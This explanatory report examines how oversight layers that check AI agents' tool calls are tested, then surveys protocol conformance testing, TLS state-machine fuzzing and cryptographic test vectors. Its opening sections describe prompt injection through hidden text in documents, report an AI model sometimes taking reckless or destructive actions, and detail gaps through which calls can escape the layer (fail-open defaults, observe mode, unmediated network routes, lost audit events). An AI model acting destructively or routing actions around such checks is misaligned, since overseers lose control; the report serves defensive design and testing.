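# Testing the oversight layer around AI agents: what conformance suites show and what they miss

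## What is the oversight layer around an AI agent, and what should it do?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and acts through tools, which are functions or services outside the model, such as a web search, a file reader or a payment system. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with particular arguments. An oversight layer is software around the agent that checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs. It allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person, and records the decision. Some researchers call it a governance layer, guardrails or middleware.

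*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) illustrates the oversight layer's job with a research assistant that may search company filings for up to 100 results per search. Suppose the operator also lists the network destinations the assistant may contact. Both rules are easy to write down, and an operator might put them in the model's instructions and add no other safeguard.

### Why instructions to the model are not enough

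A language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. A sentence hidden in a company filing can therefore work as an instruction to the assistant that reads it, which is called prompt injection. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. The post recommends using deterministic safeguards outside the model to constrain what the system can do.

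Developers have made the attack much harder since then. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a general test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The 2.0% rate is small for one assistant but more worrying for a company whose agents read strangers' text all day.

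An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic wrote that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as untrusted whether a bad call comes from an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task. It also explains why normal access control is not enough. An agent assigned to summarise one engineering project may hold a credential that opens many, and the database treats reads from the other projects as equally valid even though they are not part of the job.

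### One search, step by step

If the assistant issues a search with a limit of 500 results, the oversight layer has to catch the call before it runs. A place where it can do so is called an interception point. Oathpost, the oversight layer that Shaw built and studied, has four: a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's own program, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the agent's network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

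The code at the interception point, called the front end, turns the call into a structured description. In Oathpost, this contains the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination if there is one, and some counts of recent calls. The front end sends the description to the decision point, which evaluates it against the policy. The decision point has no other information about the call. If the front end drops the limit of 500, the decision point will evaluate a different search from the one requested, even if it applies the policy correctly.

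Oathpost's decision point evaluates every rule for the caller's role and returns pass, fail or not applicable for each. The request fails the rule that caps results, so the decision is DENY, and the answer lists all the reasons, not just the first. This doesn't require a language model. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), for instance, a rule engine alone makes the decision.

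Other designs can do more than allow or deny a call. *Agentao* (2026) describes a decision function whose middle outcome is a prompt for confirmation. In the design of Millstone and colleagues, a deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent and is denied if none arrives before it expires. Their layer can also cap the number of results, so a search for 500 filings would return 100, whereas Oathpost refuses that search. Either behaviour can be correct, so a tester can call one an error only after someone has written down which was intended.

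Enforcing a decision is a separate step from making it, and a correct DENY has no effect if the front end forwards the call anyway. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to make enforcement hard to skip. A connector holds the credentials for the target system, so the agent never has them. The connector must obtain a current allowance from the oversight layer before it invokes a consequential action.

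### Observe or enforce, closed or open

The assistant's operator can run the layer in enforce mode or observe mode. In enforce mode, a search runs only if the decision is ALLOW. In observe mode, the decision point applies the same rules and records the same DENY, but the search for 500 results still runs. Operators use observe mode to introduce a policy without disrupting people's work. A tester who checks only whether the search ran cannot tell observe mode from a layer that has failed to block the search.

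The other setting determines what happens when no decision arrives, perhaps because the decision point has crashed. A fail-closed layer refuses the call, while a fail-open layer lets it proceed, in Oathpost's case with an alert. Failing open is attractive because an outage in the oversight layer doesn't stop the business. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a reason for caution about such defaults: people quickly notice a mistake that refuses access, but one that grants it may go unnoticed in normal use.

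Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles in enforce mode. An operator who switches the research assistant to enforce mode and changes nothing else will block oversized searches while the decision point is running and may let them through while it is down. Millstone and colleagues chose the opposite, closing the path on any failure to establish identity or to load or evaluate the policy.

### The audit record

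The last part of the layer is the record, which an operator may have to show to an auditor or a regulator. Oathpost writes an audit event for each decision before it sends the answer. If the write fails, the front end gets an error instead of a decision (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*). The event contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier linking it to the request.

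The events form a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes. Each event's fingerprint covers the event itself together with the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th event in a standard written form, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, SHA-256 is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone changes a DENY to an ALLOW in event 40, its fingerprint changes, and the stored fingerprints no longer match from that point on. The log in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* lacks this protection. It identifies the policy version behind each decision and is append-only, but it is not tamper-evident.

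A chain reveals changes to its middle, but it can't show that the newest events are missing, because the remaining links still match. Shaw deliberately caused such a loss by letting the database confirm writes before they reached the disk, then crashing it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, and every chain still verified. Detecting the loss requires a record outside the chain of where it ended, such as a copy of the latest fingerprint or the clients' own notes of what they received.

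An auditor also cannot treat an ALLOW in the log as proof that the search ran, because Oathpost records its decision before it answers. In 70 runs with injected faults, 287 requests left a recorded decision but got no answer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller record that combines the decision with reports from the components that carried it out.

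### What the layer has to guarantee

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report by a panel working for the US Air Force, considered shared computers whose legitimate users might write hostile programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The report required this mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

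The panel applied these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely. It was not safe from tampering either, since several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

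Saltzer and Schroeder gave constant invocation its usual name, complete mediation. Every access to every object must be checked, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the research assistant, this means that no search or network request reaches the outside world without passing through an interception point. Tamperproofing means that the agent cannot alter the policy, the decision point or the log.

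### What a test can reach

A conformance suite is a set of tests, derived from a specification, for judging whether an implementation follows it. Much of the suite is made up of test vectors, each of which pairs a fixed input with the output the specification requires. For the filing search, one vector might pair a request for 101 results with a DENY that names the results cap as the failing rule, and another might pair a request for exactly 100 with an ALLOW.

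The oracle is the rule for deciding whether an observed result is correct. Often it just compares the result with the expected output, but somebody still has to choose what to compare. If the oracle checks only the decision, a test will pass even when the layer refuses a search for the wrong reason or without leaving a record.

A negative test checks that an implementation rejects what it should reject, such as the request for 101 results or a malformed request. A layer that allowed everything would pass a suite without negative tests. Everyday use won't make up for their absence, because normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed. The suite that ships with Oathpost therefore has 13 malformed requests alongside its 186 ordinary cases.

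Input-output tests only partly check Anderson's requirements. Anderson required a small mechanism so that people could establish that it works correctly in all cases. The tests give evidence of correctness for the cases they contain, but they cannot cover all cases when a search query may be any text, and they do not measure how small or analysable the code is. They mostly cannot check complete mediation, because a test sends a request to the layer and examines the response, so it cannot detect requests that never reach the layer. Testers can try particular forms of tampering, but Anderson wrote that an attack team's failure to find a flaw gives "no basis for asserting that a system is secure".

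### Four separate questions

People who ask whether an oversight layer "works" may mean any of four things. Does the layer follow its specification? Is the specification adequate? Does the layer withstand unexpected or hostile input? Does every action pass through it? A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the others.

Conformance suites are best suited to testing whether the oversight layer follows its specification. For example, if the policy caps results at 100, the layer should allow 100, refuse 101 and record both decisions.

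Whether the specification is adequate depends on what the operator wanted from it. A layer can conform to its specification without doing what the operator wanted, as the assistant's list of permitted destinations shows. When a front end reports no destination, Oathpost marks the destination rule "not applicable" and lets the call proceed. Two cases in its test suite require that result, so the layer conforms, but an operator who expected the list to restrict the assistant gets no restriction at that interception point. Some goals can't be reduced to a rule about single calls. Millstone and colleagues note that a series of individually acceptable actions can cross a cumulative limit. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives the example of a purchasing agent, where a runtime check can enforce "only approved vendors" but "supplier ranking should remain fair" needs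 human judgment. Koch considers a badly placed runtime rule a design failure even when it executes correctly.

Robustness concerns the inputs and conditions that the test suite leaves out. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. A prompt-injected assistant may pick any tool name, argument or destination that its interface can express, and a test suite will cover only some of them. Shaw's generated tests found an unusual argument value for which one front end never consulted the decision point, though the suite's own cases had all passed.

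Whether every action passes through the oversight layer depends on how the system is deployed, and careful design of the decision point cannot ensure it. Shaw's two studies assume that every action does, as do Millstone and colleagues. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* has engineers list every operation that can change a record, and older programs and administrators' consoles must either call the layer or count as outside its scope. The audit log is little help in finding what this inventory missed. If the research assistant has a second route to the network, requests sent that way leave no event in the log's chain, and the chain still passes verification.

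## What can conformance testing prove about a protocol implementation?

Telecommunications engineers had to check products against specifications long before anyone built an oversight layer. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two systems exchange, and one maker's equipment is of little use on a network if it can't exchange messages with another's. In the 1980s, standards bodies were writing a large family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). They wanted test results to be comparable between laboratories, so that nobody would have to retest the same product.

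A single failed test can prove that an implementation breaks its specification. Passed tests prove much less, and how much depends on what the tester can safely assume about the implementation's internals.

### How the telecommunications bodies organised testing

ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, set out the general method of conformance testing in Recommendation X.290 (ITU-T, 1995). The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the same text as ISO/IEC 9646-1. The first edition dates from 1988, and ITU-T still lists the 1995 edition as in force.

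Testing begins with the supplier filling in a questionnaire, called an implementation conformance statement, that lists the product's capabilities and options. Because protocols have many options, the laboratory uses the statement to test the product against only the requirements that apply to it. The laboratory also checks from the statement that the protocol permits this combination of capabilities. Oversight layers need a similar statement because some refuse an oversized search and others trim it, and the tester needs to know which behaviour to expect.

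Tests exist in two forms. An abstract test case describes what the tester does and which verdict follows from each observable outcome. It doesn't depend on particular equipment, so several laboratories can build their tools from one published suite. An executable test case is a version of it that runs on a laboratory's own machines. Mistakes in tests are common enough to need a rule, under which the laboratory records a test case error and gives the product no verdict. ETSI's *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM); Tutorial on protocol conformance testing* (1991), from the European telecommunications standards institute, lists the questions to ask when observed behaviour doesn't match expected behaviour, including whether the product is wrong, the specification is ambiguous or the test is biased.

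A point of control and observation is a place where the tester can send inputs and watch outputs. X.290 treats the product as a black box. In principle, the tester can work from above the implementation, where local software uses it, and from below, where messages arrive from the network. Suppliers don't have to give access to the upper side, so some activity may stay hidden. The choice of points limits what a test of an oversight layer can establish. A tester who watches only the decision point can confirm that it answered DENY, but needs a second point at the search tool to confirm that the search did not run.

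Each completed test gets one of three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the outcome gives evidence of conformance to the requirement under test, and the tester saw nothing that breaks the specification.
- **Fail:** the outcome shows a breach of that requirement, or includes at least one event that the specification forbids.
- **Inconclusive:** the outcome supports neither verdict.

Suppose a test expects the oversight layer to block a search, but the search tool crashes during the test. The search did not run, but nobody can tell whether the layer would have blocked it. The verdict should be inconclusive, but an oracle that checks only whether the search ran would record a pass.

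According to ITU-T, conformance testing does not assess performance, robustness or reliability. ITU-T considers exhaustive testing impractical because most protocols are so complex that it would be technically unmanageable and too expensive. Testing cannot guarantee conformance because "it detects errors rather than their absence". Passing a suite gives confidence that the product behaves correctly in representative cases. The standard does not cover certification, an administrative step that may follow testing.

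Conformance testing excludes robustness, but the standard's behaviour tests do include invalid messages. A negative test can check the response to a malformed message only if the specification requires a particular response, which makes it a matter of conformance. Otherwise, the tester has no correct answer to compare with the product's response.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

Mathematicians and engineers have worked out fairly exactly when passing a set of tests can prove that an implementation has no errors. They usually model the implementation as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states. The input and the current state alone determine the machine's output and its next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile that is locked until someone inserts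 a coin, so the same push on the bar has a different result before and after.

Without further assumptions, no finite test suite can prove that an implementation conforms to its specification. If the longest test has N inputs, an implementation could follow the specification for its first N inputs, then deviate from it, and still pass every test. In tutorial slides, Peleska calls this the "time-bomb problem" and gives the example of a counter that eventually overflows.

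Such an implementation needs extra states to count the inputs it has received, so a tester who can put a limit on the number of states can rule it out. Vaandrager and Melse trace this idea to Edward Moore's 1956 thought experiments and Frederick Hennie's 1964 work. Moore already knew that the amount of testing required could grow badly. One of his examples was a machine that works like a combination lock, which a tester can't distinguish from a simpler machine without entering the right sequence.

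*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gave a practical procedure, now called the W-method, which Vasilevskii had found independently. Interest then faded until the late 1980s, when engineers needed ways to test communication protocols. *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1996) surveyed the field and cited 153 works.

The W-method builds each test from three pieces:

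(inputs that reach a known state) · (up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs) · (inputs that tell states apart)

Here k is the number of states the implementation may have beyond those in the specification. The middle piece can contain k inputs to reach one of these hidden states and one more to try a transition out of it.

The last piece catches a kind of error that simpler suites miss. Chow separated operation errors, in which the machine gives the wrong output, from transfer errors, in which it gives the right output but moves to the wrong state. A suite that takes every transition once will find all the operation errors but can miss transfer errors, because their effect appears only at a later input.

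Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) state in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* that if an implementation has at most k extra states and passes the whole suite, it gives the same outputs as the specification on every one of the infinitely many possible input sequences. A finite number of tests can therefore prove equivalence, but the proof depends on the value of k, which the tester can't observe in a black box. The first step in Chow's procedure is to estimate the maximum number of states, and "human judgment must be used" to do it.

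### The arithmetic for an approval gate

One small part of an oversight layer is a gate that holds an action until a person approves it. The gate has three states (idle, waiting and approved) and accepts ten inputs, including *submit*, *approve*, *reject*, *cancel* and *run*. It starts in the idle state. The tester reaches the waiting state with *submit*, and the approved state with *submit* followed by *approve*. The tester can tell the states apart with a single input, *run*, which returns "nothing submitted" when the gate is idle, "not yet approved" when it is waiting and "done" when it is approved.

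Suppose the programmer made a transfer error, so that when someone cancels an approved action, the gate replies "cancelled" but stays in the approved state. A test that stops at that reply will pass. The W-method adds *run* to the end of the test, and the gate then replies "done" where the specification requires "nothing submitted".

With ten inputs, a tester has 10^(k+1) strings of the full length to try from each state. The gate has three states and needs only one distinguishing input, so the whole suite has at most 3 × 10^(k+1) tests. The last column assumes that a tester can run ten tests a second.

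| Extra states allowed (k) | Strings from each state | Tests in all, at most | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3.5 days |

Other machines need more distinguishing inputs. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives a general upper bound of n² × p^(k + 1) tests, where n is the number of states in the specification, p is the number of inputs and k is the number of hidden states. For the gate, that would be 90, 9,000 and 9,000,000 tests. The number of hidden states matters far more than the number in the specification, because only k is in the exponent.

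Five extra states is a small allowance, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, as Vaandrager and Melse point out. One forgotten flag could turn the gate's three states into six, and two could make twelve. That would be nine extra states, which would require ten billion strings from each state and about 95 years of testing. Peleska notes that a computer's memory limits how many states it can have, but that limit is far too large to help a tester.

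Vaandrager and Melse show that the same tests can prove more. They assume that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of one the tester already knows how to reach, instead of limiting the number of states. They prove that several established methods, including Chow's, are complete under this assumption too. For the gate with k = 2, the 3,000 tests then cover implementations with up to 311 states, provided that every state is within two inputs of a known one. This assumption suits ordinary mistakes better, since a forgotten flag usually takes effect soon after something sets it. The assumption doesn't help with a counter that changes the gate's behaviour after the hundredth request.

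The example also assumes that the gate has only ten inputs. A real *submit* carries a tool name and arguments, and the tester has grouped all of these into one input, assuming the gate treats them alike. If the gate treats one argument value differently, the guarantee doesn't apply. The front-end fault that Shaw's generated tests exposed in Oathpost was of this kind.

### What state machines revealed in TLS

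In security software, this theory is best known for its use on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which client and server agree on algorithms, establish keys, switch to encryption and confirm that they both saw the same messages. The order of these steps matters because a server that lets a client skip one may end up with a connection that looks secure but is not.

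In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, de Ruiter and Poll (2015) inferred state machines from the software because the TLS specifications did not contain one. They gave a learning program called LearnLib a short list of message types and a command to reset the connection. A test harness turned each message type into network packets. LearnLib sent the messages in many orders and proposed a state machine that would explain the replies.

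The researchers checked each proposed machine by using the W-method in reverse, treating the machine as the specification and the TLS software as the implementation, and allowing for two extra states. If a test exposed a difference, LearnLib revised its proposal and tried again. The researchers also stopped extending sequences once a connection closed, because nothing interesting can happen after that. For one server, this cut the number of checking sequences from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over four hours to 27 minutes.

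De Ruiter and Poll examined nine implementations and found new security flaws in three of them: GnuTLS, Oracle's Java Secure Socket Extension and OpenSSL. The Java server could accept unencrypted data on a connection that both applications treated as secure. GnuTLS could lose the record of earlier messages that its integrity check relied on. OpenSSL could use the same keys in both directions. The developers fixed all three.

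Earlier tools had missed these flaws because most altered the contents of single messages, especially certificates, and others checked how an administrator had configured the server. The flaws involved the order of messages, which an ordinary client never gets wrong. De Ruiter and Poll describe much of their method as negative testing, since most of the sequences LearnLib tried were ones a server should reject.

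The models also show how many hidden states real products have. The two simplest servers had six states, while an older version of OpenSSL with a known vulnerability had sixteen. With the seven message types in that experiment, a tester who started from a six-state specification and wanted the full guarantee for ten extra states would have needed about two billion strings from each state. LearnLib found the sixteen states in 31 minutes because it added each new state to its proposal, so the allowance of two extra states applied beyond those it had already found. But it can miss a state further away than the allowance and still report a finished model.

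De Ruiter and Poll acknowledge that their method would miss a deliberate backdoor that opens after a particular message has arrived 100 times, as well as mistakes in reading the contents of a message. It would not have caught Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug of the previous year. A person also had to look at each model and decide which behaviour was wrong. Each of the nine servers produced a different model, often because the specification left the choice of error message to the programmer, and most of the differences were harmless.

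Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, tested TLS state machines at the same time but took the opposite approach. They wrote a reference state machine by hand and used it to generate message sequences for testing the software. Both teams found the Java flaw, but their lists of problems differed, partly because their test harnesses supported different TLS features. Neither team could find flaws in features that its test messages didn't exercise.

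Later researchers tested a wider range of messages. *Systematic Fuzzing and Testing of TLS Libraries* (2016) introduced TLS-Attacker, a framework that lets a tester change any byte at any point in an exchange. Walz and Sikora, in *Exploiting Dissent*, used differential testing, which sends the same input to several implementations and looks for differences in their responses, so testers don't have to specify the correct answer first. Lenaerts (2026), in *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS*, applied a tool that can find errors in a protocol's logic as well as in memory handling.

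*Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, tried to learn the state machines of live servers at 7,337 internet domains, all from organisations that invite security research. It obtained 1,304 models. Eleven domains had a flaw that let an attacker tamper with the handshake without leaving a trace in the record that both sides check. Two more had padding oracles, meaning that their error responses leaked information about encrypted data. The study attributed the handshake flaw to Citrix NetScaler, a commercial product that earlier studies of open-source libraries would not have covered.

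Maehren and colleagues lost some of the certainty that Chow's method offers because they tested live servers. They used up to 60 message types, and the average model had 21 states. Allowing for just two extra states would have meant sending 216,000 strings from each state, or about 4.5 million per server. They relied mainly on 42,000 random sequences per state, together with known-good handshakes and checks for suspected faults. Servers also gave inconsistent answers, for instance because several machines with different software shared one address. When that happened, the researchers repeated the sequence seven times and took the most common reply. They therefore call each model a hypothesis. They never got a finished model for more than three-quarters of the servers that supported TLS, so their figures are weak evidence of how common such flaws are across the internet.

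### Why working together is weaker evidence than conforming

Suppliers often offer a simpler kind of evidence by showing that their product already works with everyone else's. ITU-T accepts basic interconnection tests, which check whether two systems can connect at all, as a way to find severe faults with little effort before the main suite begins. But it calls these tests inappropriate, on their own, as a basis for a supplier's claim of conformance.

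The TLS results show why. All three flawed products could complete normal connections, and people used them every day. When two products work together, each receives only the messages that the other normally sends. A correct client doesn't skip a step of the handshake, so years of trouble-free service don't test how the server would respond to a client that did. Similarly, months of requests between a front end and a decision point test only the calls that the agent happened to make.

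Tolerance of errors weakens the evidence further. Many internet programmers follow Postel's law, which advises them to be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. A liberal server works with more clients, including faulty ones, because it overlooks their errors. De Ruiter and Poll suggest that this habit may explain some of the variety they found, and they consider it risky for security protocols. Maehren and colleagues found 89 servers that ignored a message which the current version of TLS explicitly requires them to answer by ending the connection, a fault that visitors to those sites would not notice.

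ITU-T describes conformance as necessary for interworking but not sufficient. Two conforming products can still fail to work together because they chose different options or set different time limits, so ITU-T recommends a trial connection as well as the test suite. Calling conformance necessary is too strong if taken literally. Those 89 servers break a rule and still work well with ordinary browsers, and two products whose programmers misread the same sentence in the same way may also work together.

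## What have cryptographic test vectors caught and missed?

Cryptography is a favourable case for conformance testing. A hash function, for example, has exactly one correct output for each input, so testers don't have to argue about what counts as correct. The functions are also small, public and heavily used, and engineers have tested them with fixed vectors since the 1970s. Those vectors catch many ordinary programming errors. They have also missed serious errors for years, usually because no vector included the kind of input or order of calls that triggered them.

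### How NIST tests an algorithm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program with the Canadian government in 1995. The programme assures federal agencies in both countries that a product implements an algorithm as the standard specifies. *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* (Keller, 2015) describes its main types of test.

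A known-answer test is a plain test vector whose input exercises a particular component. For example, the AES cipher replaces bytes using a fixed table, and one group of vectors exercises that table. If a programmer has mistyped an entry, the code will give the wrong output for a vector that uses it.

Many algorithms split a message into blocks and carry information from each block to the next. The multi-block message test checks this with messages that are several blocks long but always a whole number of blocks, so it doesn't test the code that handles a partial block at the end.

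The Monte Carlo test looks for flaws that the hand-picked inputs missed, by feeding the algorithm its own outputs. Celi (2026), in *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification*, gives the procedure for SHA-3, a family of hash functions that NIST standardised in 2015:

mᵢ = SHA3(mᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 1,000

The tester starts from a random seed m₀, reports m₁₀₀₀, and uses it as the seed for the next round, for 100 rounds in total. An error in any of the 100,000 computations will almost certainly change every later value, so comparing the 100 reported values checks all the computations. NIST's predecessor introduced this kind of test in 1977 for encryption hardware, partly to rule out devices built just to pass the fixed vectors.

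The messages in those 100,000 computations vary little in length, because each one after the seed is itself a SHA-3 output. In the 256-bit version, these messages are 256 bits long and a block holds 1,088 bits, so the test hardly ever runs the code that handles a second block. Separate functional tests use random messages of other lengths, from 0 to 65,536 bits.

### Automated delivery

Accredited laboratories used to generate the vectors with a program from NIST. In 2019, NIST began moving the work to its own servers, which use the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol. The developer's software first sends the server a list of what the implementation supports, such as the message lengths it accepts. The server generates matching vectors and sends the inputs. A test harness written by the developer runs the implementation on those inputs and returns the outputs, which the server checks.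 Developers can use a free demonstration server as often as they like, but only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate.

NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes this testing as "entirely black-box", because NIST never receives the implementation. The test server therefore relies on the supplier's declaration of what the implementation supports, much as a telecommunications laboratory relies on the conformance statement. If a supplier declares support for short messages only, the server sends only short messages, even if customers later use longer ones.

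NIST also doesn't control the harness. When an invalid input produces an error, NIST can't easily tell whether the library or the harness rejected it. Testers of oversight layers could have the same problem. If a supplier's harness corrects a malformed request before passing it to the decision point, the test no longer shows how the decision point handles malformed requests.

### Positive and negative vectors

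Most of NIST's tests are positive tests, which supply valid inputs and check the results. According to Keller, NIST uses positive tests where an implementation has to compute something, such as a signature, and negative tests mainly where it has to verify something. To test signature verification, NIST introduces errors into some of the values and checks that the implementation detects them.

*ACVP KAS ECC SP800-56Ar3* (2020) applies the same idea to key agreement, in which two parties derive a shared secret. The server generates a complete exchange and changes a key or a hash in it, and the implementation must report the error.

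An oversight layer is more like a signature verifier than a hash function, because much of its job is to refuse things. Any message can be used to test a hash function, since every message has a correct hash. To write a useful test vector for a verifier, someone must first think of a specific way an input could be wrong.

NIST has added more negative tests for its newest algorithms. One of these algorithms is ML-KEM, a method for establishing shared keys that NIST standardised in 2024 to resist attacks by quantum computers. In October 2025, the open-source Java project OpenJDK noted that NIST's ML-KEM vectors had gained two functions for checking whether an implementation rejects bad keys. NIST also requires validated products to run self-tests of ML-KEM decryption that cover both acceptance and rejection.

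### Half the reference code had bugs

NIST chose SHA-3 through a public competition that began in 2007. Each entry included a reference implementation and known-answer and Monte Carlo vectors, which the designers generated by running their own code. The vectors could therefore show that another implementation agreed with the designers' code, but not that either was correct.

Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, went back to this code and found bugs in 41 of 86 reference implementations. Their tests did not need to know the correct hash of anything. Instead, they checked properties that every hash function should have:

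- A change to any bit of the message should change the hash.
- A change to the memory just beyond the message's last bit should not.
- Hashing a message in pieces should give the same result as hashing it all at once.

The competition's experts eliminated weak algorithms but did little about faulty code. *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) reports that the tests found bugs in 24 of the 51 first-round entries (47%), 5 of the 14 second-round entries (36%) and 2 of the 5 finalists (40%). The later groups are small, but the results give no sign that the surviving entries had much better code.

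BLAKE was one of the faulty finalists. Its code could lose part of a message that arrived in pieces, which gave an attacker a simple way to change the message without changing its hash. The bug went unnoticed for seven years. Every implementation the BLAKE team submitted had the same bug, which engineers call a common-mode fault, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed it.

A bug like BLAKE's would defeat a hash-chained log such as Oathpost's. Oathpost uses SHA-256, which the BLAKE bug did not affect, but the log's guarantee depends on the hashing code as well as the algorithm.

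Tests of general properties have worked on other kinds of cryptography too. Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia (2024) adapted them for post-quantum key exchange and signatures, and applied them to successive versions of LibOQS, a collection of such schemes. They found crashes, memory errors, and implementations that failed to detect altered encrypted messages, even though the designs' claimed security level rules this out.

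### Apple's validated library

Most of NIST's hash tests once used messages of at most 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. In its documentation, NIST called messages of roughly this size adequate for finding errors, even though the SHA-3 competition had included a test with a one-gigabyte message.

In *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, Mouha and Celi (2020) tested longer messages on CoreCrypto, the cryptographic library in Apple's phones and computers. Inputs of about 4 gigabytes or more sent 11 of its 12 hash functions into an infinite loop. The bug also affected functions built on them, including signature verification. It was present in every version of CoreCrypto then validated under the federal standard.

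The bug occurred because part of the code treated a message's length as a 32-bit number, which can't represent lengths beyond 4 gigabytes. When a longer message arrived, the program subtracted the wrong amount from the length still to be processed and never reached the end. The shortest message that triggered the bug was about 500,000 times as long as the longest in the validation tests.

Apple fixed the library in October 2019, and NIST introduced the Large Data Test in response to the bug. A message of several gigabytes doesn't fit in an ordinary test file, so the server sends a short pattern and a total length, and the harness repeats the pattern until it reaches that length. Mouha reports that the test has since detected bugs in two other widely used programs, Mozilla's NSS library and the SHA-3 code in the encryption program GnuPG.

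The test is still optional. Celi describes it as available by special request, with a choice of 1, 2, 4 or 8 gigabytes. A small device may not have enough memory to run it, but a supplier whose device does have enough can also decline it.

### The error in the SHA-3 designers' own code

Keccak won the competition and became SHA-3. The 2018 tests found no bugs in its code, but Keccak's reference code had contained a serious memory error since January 2011, when the designers submitted their final version. An attacker who could choose the input might make the program write outside the memory set aside for it and, in some circumstances, run code of the attacker's choice. Mouha reported the error in 2022, and the designers and the main affected projects released fixes that October.

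The algorithm was sound, and independent implementations such as OpenSSL's did not have the bug. Versions of Python and PHP did, because their developers had copied the designers' code. The designers introduced the bug after Keccak's earlier submissions, when they changed one variable from 64 bits to 32, a mistake very similar to Apple's.

The Large Data Test could not have found this bug, even though it uses long messages, because it delivers each message all at once. Programs can also give a hash function a message in several pieces, and the error occurred only when a very large piece followed a smaller one. The 2018 tests delivered messages in pieces but did not use long messages.

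Mouha found the error with KLEE, a program that analyses code instead of running fixed vectors through it. Mouha and Celi then proposed a test for NIST's suite that would deliver a message in several pieces, any of which could be very large. Celi's April 2026 specification still has only four types of test for these functions: functional, Monte Carlo, variable-output and large-data. In the large-data test, even a library that accepts messages in pieces must take the whole message in one piece. An implementation with the same memory error could therefore pass every test in the specification.

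KLEE also exposed a bug in Grøstl, another finalist, that had been in the code since 2008. Its effect depended on the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. When built with clang, a widely used compiler, the code could ignore part of a long message. With another compiler, the bug would probably have crashed the program. A test result therefore applies to a particular build, and a supplier who changes the compiler should run the tests again.

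### Turning known bugs into vectors

Wycheproof is a public collection of test vectors started by cryptographers at Google. Unlike NIST's programme, it is based on known attacks and mistakes. For each mistake, the cryptographers found an input that correct and faulty code would handle differently, and recorded it with the correct result.

According to skills.sh's *wycheproof* (2026), a guide to using the collection, each vector has one of three labels. An implementation should accept a "valid" input and reject an "invalid" one. The third label, "acceptable", keeps testers from treating every difference between libraries as a bug.

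Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes a test of elliptic, a JavaScript library with over 10 million downloads a week. An intern at the security firm ran the Wycheproof vectors against the library in July 2024. Some vectors failed, so the intern read the relevant source code to separate real errors from false alarms, and found five real errors, two of them more serious than the rest.

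A negative vector exposed one of the serious errors. In the type of signature involved, one number must be smaller than a fixed limit. Verification uses arithmetic that wraps round at this limit, so a number that is too large can give the same result as a correct one unless the software explicitly checks its size. Elliptic did not, so someone who had seen a valid signature could make a second one that elliptic would accept for the same message. Other software would reject the second signature, which could be a serious problem in systems whose members must all agree on what is valid.

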